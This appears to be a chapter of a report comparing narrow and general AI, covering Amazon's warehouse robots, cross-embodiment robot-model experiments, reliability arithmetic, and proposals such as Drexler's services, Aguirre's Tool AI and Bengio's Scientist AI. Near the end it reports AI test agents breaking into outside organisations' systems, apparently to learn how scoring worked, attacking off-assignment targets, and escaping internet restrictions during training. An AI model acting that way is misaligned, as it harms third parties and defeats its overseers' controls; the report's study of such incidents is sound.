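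Robin, an Amazon robot arm that lifts packages from a moving pile, shows that a warehouse can tolerate frequent failures. Amazon replaced its hand-written rules for choosing the next package with a model trained on past picks, and the success rate rose from 92.28 to 93.73 per cent. A later learned method, described in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), had 20 per cent fewer failures than a rule-based one over more than 2 million picks. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the arms were handling up to 6 million packages a day and had moved over 2 billion. At a success rate of 93.73 per cent, up to roughly 400,000 picks a day would fail. Robin was already a successful product with between one and two nines of reliability, in the sense of Karpathy's "march of nines".

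Other products have gone less well. In October 2025 Amazon launched Blue Jay, a set of arms working together at one station. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it as one of the company's newest operations technologies, but on 25 February 2026 Amazon added a note to the same page saying it no longer uses Blue Jay in operations. The company had claimed that the machine could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item Amazon stores. According to BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation*, Blue Jay was expensive, hard to manufacture and a poor fit with the way the warehouses worked, and a spokesperson later called it a prototype. So it may have failed as a business proposition even though its arms could pick things up.

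Amazon has also rolled out Vulcan more slowly than it expected. In May 2025, Fortune reported that further installations in the United States and Germany would come in 2026 (Hogg, 2025). By October 2026, Amazon was planning the wider rollout for 2027, although it still expected to more than double its total number of robot arms during 2026.

Amazon had more than 1.5 million employees at the end of 2025, about as many as at the end of 2021, even though it kept installing robots during those years. Its site in Tracy, California, grew from about 1,000 people in 2023 to more than 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). Amazon attributes the site's growth mainly to rising demand. A manager there estimated that one Robin arm does sorting work that used to take two to seven people. If so, steady employment would be hard to explain unless the volume of packages has grown a great deal.

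The clearer sign of displacement is in hiring plans. According to *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026), internal documents reported by the New York Times suggest that automation could let Amazon avoid more than 160,000 American hires by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033. The translators' market was affected similarly, through jobs that never appeared instead of mass dismissals. The same article cites a study that found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries in robotic warehouses than in older ones, but 77 per cent more minor injuries from strain. One of the study's researchers blames the pace that the machines set.

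General models are entering warehouses mostly as components. Amazon uses foundation models in Sparrow, an arm that handles loose items, so that engineers don't have to write rules for every product. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* describes a new version of Proteus that takes instructions in ordinary language, though Amazon was still testing it in laboratories. Sparrow gets broader training and Proteus gets an easier way to receive instructions, but each does the same work as before. Waymo uses Gemini in the same way. Robot laboratories have directly tested the separate question of whether one general robot model can replace many specialised ones.

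### How the choice of cases skews the comparison

Engineers and investors chose to automate radiology, translation and warehouse work because these jobs looked tractable, so the typical job is probably harder to automate than any of them. Radiology has digital images, plenty of data and clear tests, and Mousa calls it "a field optimized for human replacement". Translation has vast collections of texts paired with their translations, and warehouse owners can rearrange the floor.

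Developers and testers also select cases within each trade. Radiology companies built models for common scans, and the first WMT translation tests used sentences that turned out to be too easy. In warehouses, Vulcan Pick succeeds on about 91 per cent of the requests its software accepts, but on about 57 per cent of all requests. Crash rates for driverless taxis also come from selected conditions, so they may not hold on roads outside the geofence.

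There is also a bias in the other direction, because a list of famous cases will include too many jobs where automation stalled halfway. When a narrow machine takes over a whole job, people stop thinking of it as AI and stop discussing it. Automatic switchboards replaced telephone operators, and push buttons replaced lift attendants. Mousa mentions content moderation, where machines make 94 per cent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram. Radiology, by contrast, is a popular example partly because Hinton's advice turned out so badly.

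We can't tell which bias is larger, so we shouldn't count cases and conclude that narrow systems succeed in, say, three trades out of four. Comparisons within a trade are safer. When WMT gives dedicated systems and general models the same documents, a poor choice of documents affects both. Likewise, one company built both the million mobile robots and the few thousand arms, so demand, management and money were fairly similar for each. The gap in numbers is therefore good evidence that the task makes the difference, since the mobile robots move shelves in a few standard shapes while the arms handle goods in millions of shapes.

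### The four cases side by side

| | Driving | Radiology | Translation | Warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Full autonomy by 2017 (Musk) | Software better than radiologists in 5 to 10 years (Hinton) | Useful in important fields in 3 to 5 years (1954) | Full automation at least 10 years away (Amazon, 2019) |
| What narrow systems achieved | Driverless taxis inside mapped areas | Over 700 cleared models; 44% fewer readings in MASAI | Cheap, usable translation of everyday text | Over a million robots, mostly mobile |
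| What stayed in the tail | Floods, cones, school buses, hand signals | Rare or mild disease, unfamiliar hospitals | Context across a document, texts where errors are costly | Hidden, soft or tightly packed items |
| Who handles the tail | Remote assistance, or nobody if the car stays away | Radiologists | Translators, or nobody if the stakes are low | Workers at manual stations |
| Effect on workers | Fleets too small for a national effect | More posts and higher pay | Slower job growth | Steady headcount, fewer planned hires |
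| Have general models overtaken narrow ones? | No; they supply parts of the system | Not shown; general models trail experts on hard cases | Yes, on the WMT tests | No; they supply parts of the system |
| Pattern it supports | Narrow scope is enough inside a boundary | Narrow tools assist, and people keep the job | General training beats narrow training | Narrow machines win where the space suits them |

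Self-driving cars most resemble the mobile robots in Amazon's warehouses. In both cases, a company limited where the machine works and what it does, and the machine then worked without anyone steering it. The problem was easier in the warehouse because Amazon could keep the public out. Amazon's robotic arms are more like self-driving cars that still had a human driver, because a person nearby handles whatever the machine can't. But the arms became useful at around 90 per cent reliability, because somebody can pick up a dropped item.

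Translation is the exception in the last two rows, probably for two reasons. It consists of text, which language models learned from, so general training supplied almost the whole skill. It also has no deadline measured in fractions of a second, so a large, slow model can do the work itself, whereas in a Waymo taxi a model trained with Gemini can only supply hints to a faster network. Much office work resembles translation in both respects, so general training should help an invoice agent more than it has helped taxis so far. However, none of the four cases shows what happens when such an agent also chooses its own actions.

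## Robot models trained on many bodies

Waymo's taxis can't show how much general training helped, but robotics labs regularly run experiments that isolate its effect. In cross-embodiment training, a model learns from data collected by robots with different bodies, such as a light arm fixed to a table and a heavy one on wheels.

These experiments can show whether broader training makes a robot better at physical work, but they are much less able to show that it removes the kind of rare failures that delayed driverless cars.

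### How one model controls many robots

The basic recipe comes from a collaboration of 21 institutions, which O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, describe. It has roughly these steps:

1. Pool demonstrations. The project combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot.
2. Put the recordings into a common format. Each has camera images, a written instruction and the robot's actions. An action consists of the seven numbers that control one arm and its gripper.
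3. Train one network to predict the action from the images and the instruction. The network picks each number from 256 possible values, and an eighth output ends the task.
4. Convert the output for each robot. Software rescales the numbers to suit the robot in use, but the match is loose, because some robots treat them as positions and others as speeds. The same output can therefore move two robots quite differently, and the network has to tell from the images which one it is controlling.
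5. Fine-tune the network. If the pool contains too little about the target robot or job, developers train the network further on demonstrations of it. The 2023 project didn't need this step, because the robots it tested were already in the pool.

Most newer systems are vision-language-action models, which start from a network already trained on images and text. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) built one such model, π0.7, at the US start-up Physical Intelligence. It combines an open Google model of about 4 billion parameters with a smaller network that produces the movements. It plans 50 movement steps at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before planning again, so on a robot that takes 50 steps a second, it replans every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

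### What pooling achieved in 2023

O'Neill and colleagues retrained two existing Google designs on pooled data from nine kinds of robot arm. One, RT-1, was a 35-million-parameter network built for robots. The other, RT-2, was a 55-billion-parameter network that had first learned from web images and text. The researchers called the retrained versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

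Pooling data helped most where a laboratory had little of its own. In five such cases, RT-1-X's average success rate was 50 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained only on the one robot's data. A success rate of 40 per cent, for example, would become 60. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model in four of the five cases.

Where data were plentiful, pooling data from many robots made the small network perform worse. On Google's robot, RT-1 succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while RT-1-X, which was trained on the pooled data, succeeded 73 per cent of the time. On another robot, the success rate fell from 40 to 27 per cent in tests at Stanford and from 30 to 27 per cent in tests at Berkeley. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the small network couldn't absorb so much varied data. The much larger RT-2-X scored 91, 50 and 30 per cent in the same three tests.

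The most informative comparisons were between versions of RT-2 on Google's robot. One test used skills that the pool contained only for a different robot, the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded in 27 per cent of trials and RT-2-X in 76 per cent. When the researchers removed the WidowX recordings from the pool, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 43 per cent, which suggests that much of the gain came from the other robot's data.

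In a second test, the robot faced unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places, and pooling made almost no difference. The robot scored 62 per cent without it and 61 per cent with it. The researchers think RT-2 could already cope with unfamiliar scenes because of its web training. An experiment with a 5-billion-parameter version supports this explanation. Without web training, that version scored 0 per cent on the borrowed skills and 1 per cent on unfamiliar scenes, compared with 49 and 47 per cent when it started from a web-trained network.

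General training therefore helped in two ways, because the model learned to recognise things from web data and learned movements from other robots' data. Neither result shows that a model can control a robot missing from its training data, which O'Neill and colleagues didn't test. They also had no rule for predicting when pooling data from different robots would help.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

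Physical Intelligence released its first general model, π0, in October 2024, followed by π0.5 in April 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. The latest model learned from many robots, videos of people, web material and a large number of clumsy or failed attempts. A network that simply imitated all of this would average good and bad technique, so Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, its software prompts the model with quality 5 and no mistakes.

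On tasks from its training data, such as making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, π0.7 roughly matched specialist models fine-tuned for each task. In laundry and box building, it completed more successful attempts per hour than the specialists. But its training data included recordings of earlier models at work, including some of those specialists. When the researchers left out these recordings, or the quality labels, performance fell on every task they compared. So the general model did well partly because narrow models had already learned the tasks.

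Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Given sequences of three to six instructions, π0.7 clearly beat the company's earlier models. A second network, pre-trained on web images, generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These pictures improved results on oddly worded requests, such as picking up "an object I would use to eat soup".

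In the most striking test, the model had to fold laundry with a pair of UR5e arms, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of those arms doing the task. The arms are longer and heavier than most of the robots in the company's data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the arms folded shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time. Ai and colleagues compare this to expert operators controlling the arms remotely on their first attempts.

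It is harder to tell how new the other tasks were. A robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but a person told it each step, and The Decoder questioned whether the task was absent from the training data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with training data this broad, they can't easily measure how novel an instruction is. The company ran these tests itself. Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* describes the results as research rather than a deployed product. In October 2026 the company opened a test service in which customers fine-tune its models on their own data, so it still expects users to specialize them.

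Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced "motion transfer", a technique for learning from robots with different bodies. Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for one trained model on three set-ups.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two Franka arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 90% |
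| | General picking and placing | 74% |
| Apollo humanoid with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 46% |
| Apollo humanoid with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screwing one in | 36% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |

All five rates that Google DeepMind reported for the SharpaWave hands are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests 25 trials per task. If so, 92 per cent means 23 successes, and the long-run rate could be anywhere from 74 to 99 per cent. Humanoid.guide notes that there were no independent results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a page about a later version, claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates.

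*HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes how NVIDIA arranged the training data for GR00T N1, the first of its GR00T robot models, as a pyramid. Web data and videos of people formed the wide base, synthetic data formed the middle, and recordings of real robots formed the small top.

Other developers have tested GR00T against their own models. *LM-X* (2026) reports results from seven tasks on four real robots, with 20 trials per task, after fine-tuning each model on the same demonstrations. As expected in a developer's own comparison, LM-X did best, succeeding 73.5 per cent of the time, against 50.7 for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4 for π0.5. The three models were pretrained on different data, so, as the paper notes, the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

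### The same model with different data

To isolate that effect, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the data. *EgoX* (2026) did this on several robots, and *UniWAM* (2026) and *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) did it on standard sets of simulated tasks.

| Experiment | Data added | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoX* | Cross-embodiment data | 35% | 56% |
| *UniWAM* | Robot recordings | 46.2% | 67.5% |
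| *UniWAM* | Questions about images, on top of robot recordings | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| *ACE-Ego-0* | Robot recordings | 65.4% | 68.3% |

EgoX's result is an average over 13 combinations of robot and task. At 20 trials each, 13 in familiar conditions and 7 in unfamiliar ones, that would be 260 trials per version, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points. The results for single tasks are much weaker evidence, since a rise from 7 successes in 20 to 11 could easily be luck. Two of the 13 combinations didn't improve at all. Some of the gain may also have come from data on the target robot doing other tasks, which EgoX added in a further experiment.

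Robot recordings added 21 points in UniWAM's experiment and only 3 in ACE-Ego-0's. The benchmarks and starting models differ, so we can't infer a typical gain from these two results. General data didn't always help. UniWAM found no benefit from adding only questions about images to the robot recordings.

Human video helped in both experiments, but the benefit depended on how the researchers used it. Video doesn't record forces or joint angles, so software has to guess the movements. ACE-Ego-0's full model, which gives less weight to unreliable guesses, reached about 72.8 per cent. When the guesses counted as much as recorded robot actions, the figure fell to 69.2 per cent, barely above the result with robot recordings alone.

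Changing the robot's body is harder than adding data from other bodies. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) describes a test that replaced one model of robot arm with another and kept the scenes, objects and camera positions fixed. The success rate fell from 89 to 35 per cent.

### First attempts, data and final reliability

General training could help a robot in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

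- **A better first attempt in a new setting.** This has the strongest support. RT-2-X picked up skills from another robot, and π0.7 folded shirts with arms that had never done so.
- **Less data to reach a given success rate.** Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares two versions of a small model on robots that neither had met before fine-tuning. On one robot, the new version rose from 7 to 53 per cent as the hours of demonstrations per task increased, while the old one only reached 7. On the other, the new version reached 76 per cent and the old one 33. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that adapting to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. The two versions differ in more than their training data, so not all of the gain comes from pooling.
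- **Higher final reliability.** Here there is much less evidence. The best comes from a laundry-folding test that Physical Intelligence published with a partner, Weave. With Weave's data in pretraining, the same model needed 50 per cent fewer human interventions per load and had 42 per cent fewer runs of missed grasps.

The long tail in driving is a problem of achieving the last gains in reliability. In Karpathy's terms, where each nine is a tenfold cut in failures, halving interventions gains only about a third of a nine (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). The data that produced the improvement came from a company in the laundry business, so the result supports training on the right job more than training on everything.

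Reliability may also depend on precision that broad training doesn't supply. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that scaling for breadth and scaling for precision are largely separate. More varied data can teach a robot to recognise a plug it has never seen without making it better at pushing the plug into a socket with a millimetre to spare.

### Scaling laws for robot data

*Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews scaling laws for robots. Several studies found that performance improves roughly as a power of the amount of data, and that new environments and objects often help more than additional recordings of the same scene. These laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work. They don't describe how a robot keeps learning from its own work, which engineers try to make self-driving taxis do by using the fleet's logs.

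Some of these laws predict validation loss, which measures how well the network predicts recorded movements, rather than task success. *Mind to Hand* (2025) predicted this loss closely with a formula borrowed from language models, in which each further pass over the same recordings helps less than the last. But a robot whose model has a low loss can still drop a cup if small errors build up.

The company Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had pretrained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person video filmed by people, with no robot data. It reported that more pretraining alone, with the later robot training unchanged, raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. It also said that performance had not plateaued and that it saw a path to 10 million hours.

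Even if a scaling law has no plateau, very high reliability can take far more data. Suppose the failure rate falls with the square root of the amount of data (an exponent invented for illustration). A model that fails 15 per cent of the time after a million hours would fail 4.7 per cent of the time after 10 million, and would need more than 20 billion hours to fail only once in a thousand attempts. A steeper law would require less data, but Dyna's figures of 20 and 80 to 90 per cent stop at 90 per cent reliability, so they don't show what happens beyond that.

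### How far robots are from working alone

PhAIL is the closest thing to an outside test of reliability. It is a public leaderboard run by Positronic, which sells software for running robot models. According to Nebius, a cloud-computing partner in the project, PhAIL measures items moved per hour and the time between failures or human assists as a real robot moves goods from one bin to another. Positronic's slides for an April event, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), gave results for four openly available models. The best model worked at 5 per cent of human speed, and the robots went about four minutes between assists. Blocking one camera cut GR00T's score by 22 points.

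If each assist takes 30 seconds, one person could look after about eight such robots, which together would move 40 per cent as many goods as the person could by hand. A warehouse would therefore do better without these models, which came from general training. Positronic tested only open models, so the best private ones may well be more reliable.

Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms to the start-up Generalist AI, reports that Generalist's model GEN-1 reached a 99 per cent success rate. It stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and folded boxes more than 200 times without human help. If the length of the stacking run was fixed in advance, the failure rate for stacking is probably below 1 in 600. If that was the longest run the company saw, we can infer much less from it. The box-folding run is weaker evidence in either case, because a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a 13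 per cent chance of folding 200 boxes in a row.

Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, has a standard for unsupervised work of 99.9 per cent reliability and 16 hours without human intervention. The second requirement is much stricter than the first. A robot that picks an item every ten seconds makes 5,760 picks in 16 hours, so at 99.9 per cent reliability it would fail about six times. To average one intervention per 16 hours, it would need to succeed 99.98 per cent of the time or recover from most of its failures by itself. The robots in Positronic's test would have needed help about 240 times in 16 hours, rather than once.

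Experiments with 20 trials can't measure reliability at this level. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. Developers usually choose the tasks, grade the results and decide which runs to publish, and the robots mostly work in places their developers have set up. These choices matter a great deal when a company reports an absolute success rate, but less in a comparison between two versions of one model, because both versions face the same tasks.

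Household robots also need to be tracked for the harm they do, which success rates don't measure. Dropping a shirt wastes a few seconds, but dropping a pan of hot oil could injure someone. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about one per 75,000 hours at 20 miles an hour. A fleet of robots would have to work about 225,000 hours without an injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that it injures people no more often than that. A hundred robots working around the clock would need three months, which a well-funded company could afford, but only if the robots can work without someone stepping in every few minutes.

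## Narrow systems as a safer substitute for general agents

A driverless taxi can kill someone, but it can't empty a bank account or break into a company's computers. Some people who fear general agents therefore want AI to develop as a collection of systems like the taxi, each doing one kind of work within set limits. The argument has five premises:

1. Driverless taxis are useful and bounded.
2. Their bounds make them safer.
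3. People can divide other valuable work into bounded tasks.
4. Systems that do those tasks would together provide most of what general agents promise.
5. Developers would accept such systems in place of general agents.

The first premise is true, though Waymo hasn't shown that its half a million weekly rides are profitable. The other four are open to dispute, and the people who have proposed safer forms of AI disagree about which limits matter.

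### Four proposals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document or driving a car. He rejects the usual picture of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover whatever people want done. An AGI agent would need the same abilities in one opaque system, which Drexler thinks adds risk for little benefit.

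He uses self-driving cars to show how such systems learn. A car company pools the experience of its whole fleet, trains the software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. If *N* cars share the software, and the company fixes each new error as soon as one car meets it, a particular car has at most a 1 in *N* chance of being the one that meets it. For 4,000 cars that is 0.025 per cent. This assumes that the fixes work, but Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after earlier fixes. It also assumes that cars meet an error one at a time, which did not happen in San Francisco's power cut.

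Drexler would limit what a system does without limiting what it knows. Self-driving software has a bounded goal, since it drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. But a car would benefit from a component that had learned about children elsewhere, because children chase balls more often in playgrounds than on roads. In the report's terms, he favours general training with narrow scope, which he recommended years before Waymo put a Gemini-trained model in its cars.

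The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, recommends "Tool AI", which avoids that combination and stays under human control. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which is very capable, but only at Go. Aguirre would hold developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm the systems cause, even when the developers are not at fault. He considers self-driving cars autonomous but narrow, so existing rules would still cover them.

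Aguirre also wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, each with a probability and a reason to believe it. Waymo can offer something close to this for injury crashes, but nobody can for a general agent without an accepted failure rate. He hopes developers will eventually prove safety properties mathematically, such as that a person can always shut a system down. Such proofs currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

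Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that takes no actions in pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. It could help scientists directly, help researchers build more advanced AI safely, or act as a guardrail on an agent. The guardrail works in three steps:

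1. The agent proposes an action. The example in *AI Safety* (2026) is deploying a software patch.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms if the action goes ahead.
3. Software blocks the action if the probability exceeds a limit that people have set.

If an action is worth $10 and might cause $1 million of damage, the guardrail should allow it only when the probability of damage is below 1 in 100,000. Setting this limit is easy in principle, but checking that the probability estimates are accurate at that level is much harder. By the reasoning behind RAND's 275 million miles, someone would have to watch about 300,000 actions that the system rated just under the limit and see no damage from any of them.

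A predictor can also influence events through its predictions. An AI that forecasts elections might learn that some forecasts come true because voters respond to them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world. They would also ask it what would happen in a hypothetical world where it didn't exist or had no influence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor by accident. The bound is useful only if dangerous predictors are a small share of the predictors that fit the training data about equally well. There is an argument that they are, but nobody has yet established this for specific kinds of harm. The theorem also covers only dangers from the predictor itself, not those from an agent that somebody builds around it.

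Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues want specialised AI mainly because they expect it to perform better. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on fewer problems.

Their goal is a system that can quickly learn to outdo people at any useful task, and they would measure progress by how fast it learns. Such a system would not be bounded in the way a self-driving taxi is. If a taxi's software could teach itself to trade shares within days, it would be limited to driving only until someone, or the software itself, extended it to other work.

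| Proposal | What the system knows | What it may do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | As much as each task needs | One bounded task per service | Safety and ordinary good engineering |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | A little or a lot | Act within guaranteed limits, with people making the key decisions | Human control |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | As much as possible | Answer questions and veto an agent's actions | Avoiding AI with goals of its own |
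| Goldfeder and colleagues' specialists | General knowledge, then a speciality | Whatever its speciality requires | Better performance |

Driving resembles the first two proposals. It is almost the opposite of Scientist AI, since a taxi acts constantly within a small range.

### Which limits make a taxi safe

We can't settle the second premise with crash statistics, because they compare human drivers with self-driving taxis that operate within limits, and nobody has operated a self-driving taxi without those limits. But we can imagine removing the limits from a Waymo car one at a time.

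| Limit | What would change without it |
|---|---|
| Fixed actions | The software could also send messages, spend money or log in to other computers, so its worst failure would no longer be a crash |
| A goal set from outside | The software could choose its own trips and might crowd the profitable streets, but it could still only drive |
| A safe stop | A failing car would keep moving until it hit something or a person intervened |
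| Narrow training | Not much, since Waymo already uses a generally trained model that only supplies hints |

Narrow systems seem to be safer mainly because their actions are limited, and events in 2026 support this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which Anthropic had misconfigured the tests.

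In both cases people had assigned the agents a task, so having people set the goal wasn't enough to prevent the harm. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Trying to do well on the task led them to break into the computers of a company that had no part in it.

Taxis do a different kind of harm. A taxi hurts people close to it, usually one or two at a time, and its operator normally knows within minutes. The July attack reached an outside organisation and involved hundreds of agents in the same failure. By OpenAI's account, the company did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. However, nobody reported physical injuries from these cases, while Waymo's taxis had been in 183 injury crashes by the end of June.

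Narrow systems and general agents also cross boundaries for different reasons. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes because the software misjudged the scene, not because it was trying to get around the closure. A general agent is useful largely because it looks for ways around obstacles, and it can treat a badly enforced boundary as another obstacle.

The July agents were doing security work, so they had more reason to break into things than an agent that books meeting rooms. We also can't infer a rate from a few incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute measured one in a simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).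 A comparison of two models in one set-up doesn't establish a trend, but it gives some reason to doubt that better models will stay within their limits without enforcement.

Limiting a system to a few actions doesn't always make it safe either. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, although it could only buy and sell shares. The damage a car can do is limited by its speed and what it can reach, but software has no such physical limit, so its designers have to add caps, like those on the refund assistant.

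Narrow training adds little safety while the limits on a system's actions hold, but it can determine how much harm follows if they fail. A Waymo car that strayed outside its geofence could still only drive, and AlphaFold couldn't use a bank account even if it were given one. A general model that gets out of its test environment still has all its abilities.

Some narrow systems are dangerous even if they take no actions. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert AI in virology even if it only answered questions, because a person could use its answers to do harm. The taxi is safer partly because knowing how to drive isn't much help to someone who wants to kill thousands of people.

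### Can people divide the work?

Suppose a charity's office manager is organising a conference for 300 people, and the venue floods the day before. Bounded systems could do much of the resulting work. One could search for halls, another could email the registered guests, and a third could issue refunds up to the ticket price. Others could change the hotel bookings and the catering.

Somebody still has to decide whether to move the conference, postpone it or hold it online, and the decision changes what every system should do. If the only free hall is across the city, the hotel bookings may be useless. If half the speakers can't get there, moving may be worse than postponing. The manager can make these decisions herself, and the systems then save her several hours of emails and phone calls.

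If software makes the decisions, it has to set goals for the other systems and plan over many steps, which in effect makes it a general agent. This problem applies directly to Drexler's collection of services, because one of them coordinates the others. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

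Aguirre also expects people to combine narrow components into a system that is general as a whole. He thinks it can remain controllable if people understand the parts and make the important decisions. In the conference example, a planning system could draft three options with costs, and the manager could pick one before anything happens. This works when she has ten minutes to read them, but if she approves every plan without reading it, the decisions are effectively left to the planning system.

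Bounded systems are harder to justify for one-off tasks. If an engineer takes 20 hours to define, build and test a system that saves two hours per use, it has to run ten times to recover the engineer's time. Many office tasks never happen ten times in the same form. Drexler proposes automating development, and a general model may well write a small program for a one-off task in minutes. But if the model also decides what the program may do, the program's limits are only as trustworthy as the model.

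Unforeseen requests are harder for an assistant to refuse than for a taxi. A passenger whose destination is outside the geofence can call another cab. An office assistant that handles only invoices, calendars and travel has to turn away a request to find out why a customer is angry, and a person has to do the job. The third premise is therefore true of much work, but not of deciding how the pieces fit together, or of tasks too rare to be worth bounding.

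### How much of the benefit would remain?

The fourth premise seems safe if "most" means most tasks, but a few undivided tasks can limit the gains from automating the rest. By the same arithmetic as for radiologists, if bounded systems took over 80 per cent of the working time in a job, each person could do at most five times as much work. General agents could remove that limit, so using bounded systems instead would deprive people who expect very fast growth from AI of the benefit they care about most.

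Science is the strongest case for narrow or passive systems. Biologists get great value from AlphaFold although it plans no experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could also help to design experiments without pursuing any goal. Suppose two theories about a drug both give a 50 per cent chance that cells will die in experiment A, so its result can't distinguish them. For experiment B, one theory gives 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent. A scientist who asks the predictor for these four probabilities can see that B is the better experiment, because a single result from it would shift the odds between the theories by a factor of nine.

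People would still have to run the experiment, choose the next question and raise the money. Aguirre claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything" humanity wants, but admits that cures for diseases would take longer. He thinks the delay is worth it because we can build AGI later, once it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. If we build it too early, the damage may be permanent.

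His "almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die while waiting for AGI. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, each year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. Aguirre could still be right, because even a small added risk of human extinction could outweigh those deaths. With eight billion people alive, raising that risk by one percentage point would mean 80 million expected deaths, as many as in more than 130 years of such delay. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much the delay reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

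A firm that wants its invoices handled overnight would also lose something by using a narrow tool that waits for a person instead of an agent that doesn't. Narrow systems keep most of the benefit when someone can act on their answers at a convenient time, but less when the customer wants to hand over the whole problem. They may not be built at all for small markets, where few customers would share the fixed cost.

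### Would developers accept the substitute?

Drexler thought in 2019 that practical incentives to build AGI agents were "surprisingly weak", since customers want results and don't care what kind of system produces them. This forecast has held up poorly. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues described general agents as the focus of the leading AI companies. Those companies' products are not the self-modifying agents Drexler had in mind, but they resemble such agents much more than they resemble a collection of separate services. He also predicted that someone would probably build AGI anyway, unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

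The conference example shows why companies have an incentive to build general agents. A company can charge the manager more for an agent that handles the whole emergency than for a system that only sends emails, because the agent saves her hours of work. It can also sell the same agent to a law firm.

Aguirre and Bengio both plan for the possibility that developers won't accept the substitute voluntarily. Aguirre proposes strict liability and legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Bengio and colleagues recommend non-agentic AI, but also propose it as a guardrail in case society builds general agents anyway.

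Developers do restrict agents after something goes wrong. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Because tools let a model act, the pause limited what the models could do, which is also the most important limit on the taxi. But OpenAI planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause is evidence that developers will accept narrower scope in an emergency, but only weak evidence that they will accept it permanently.

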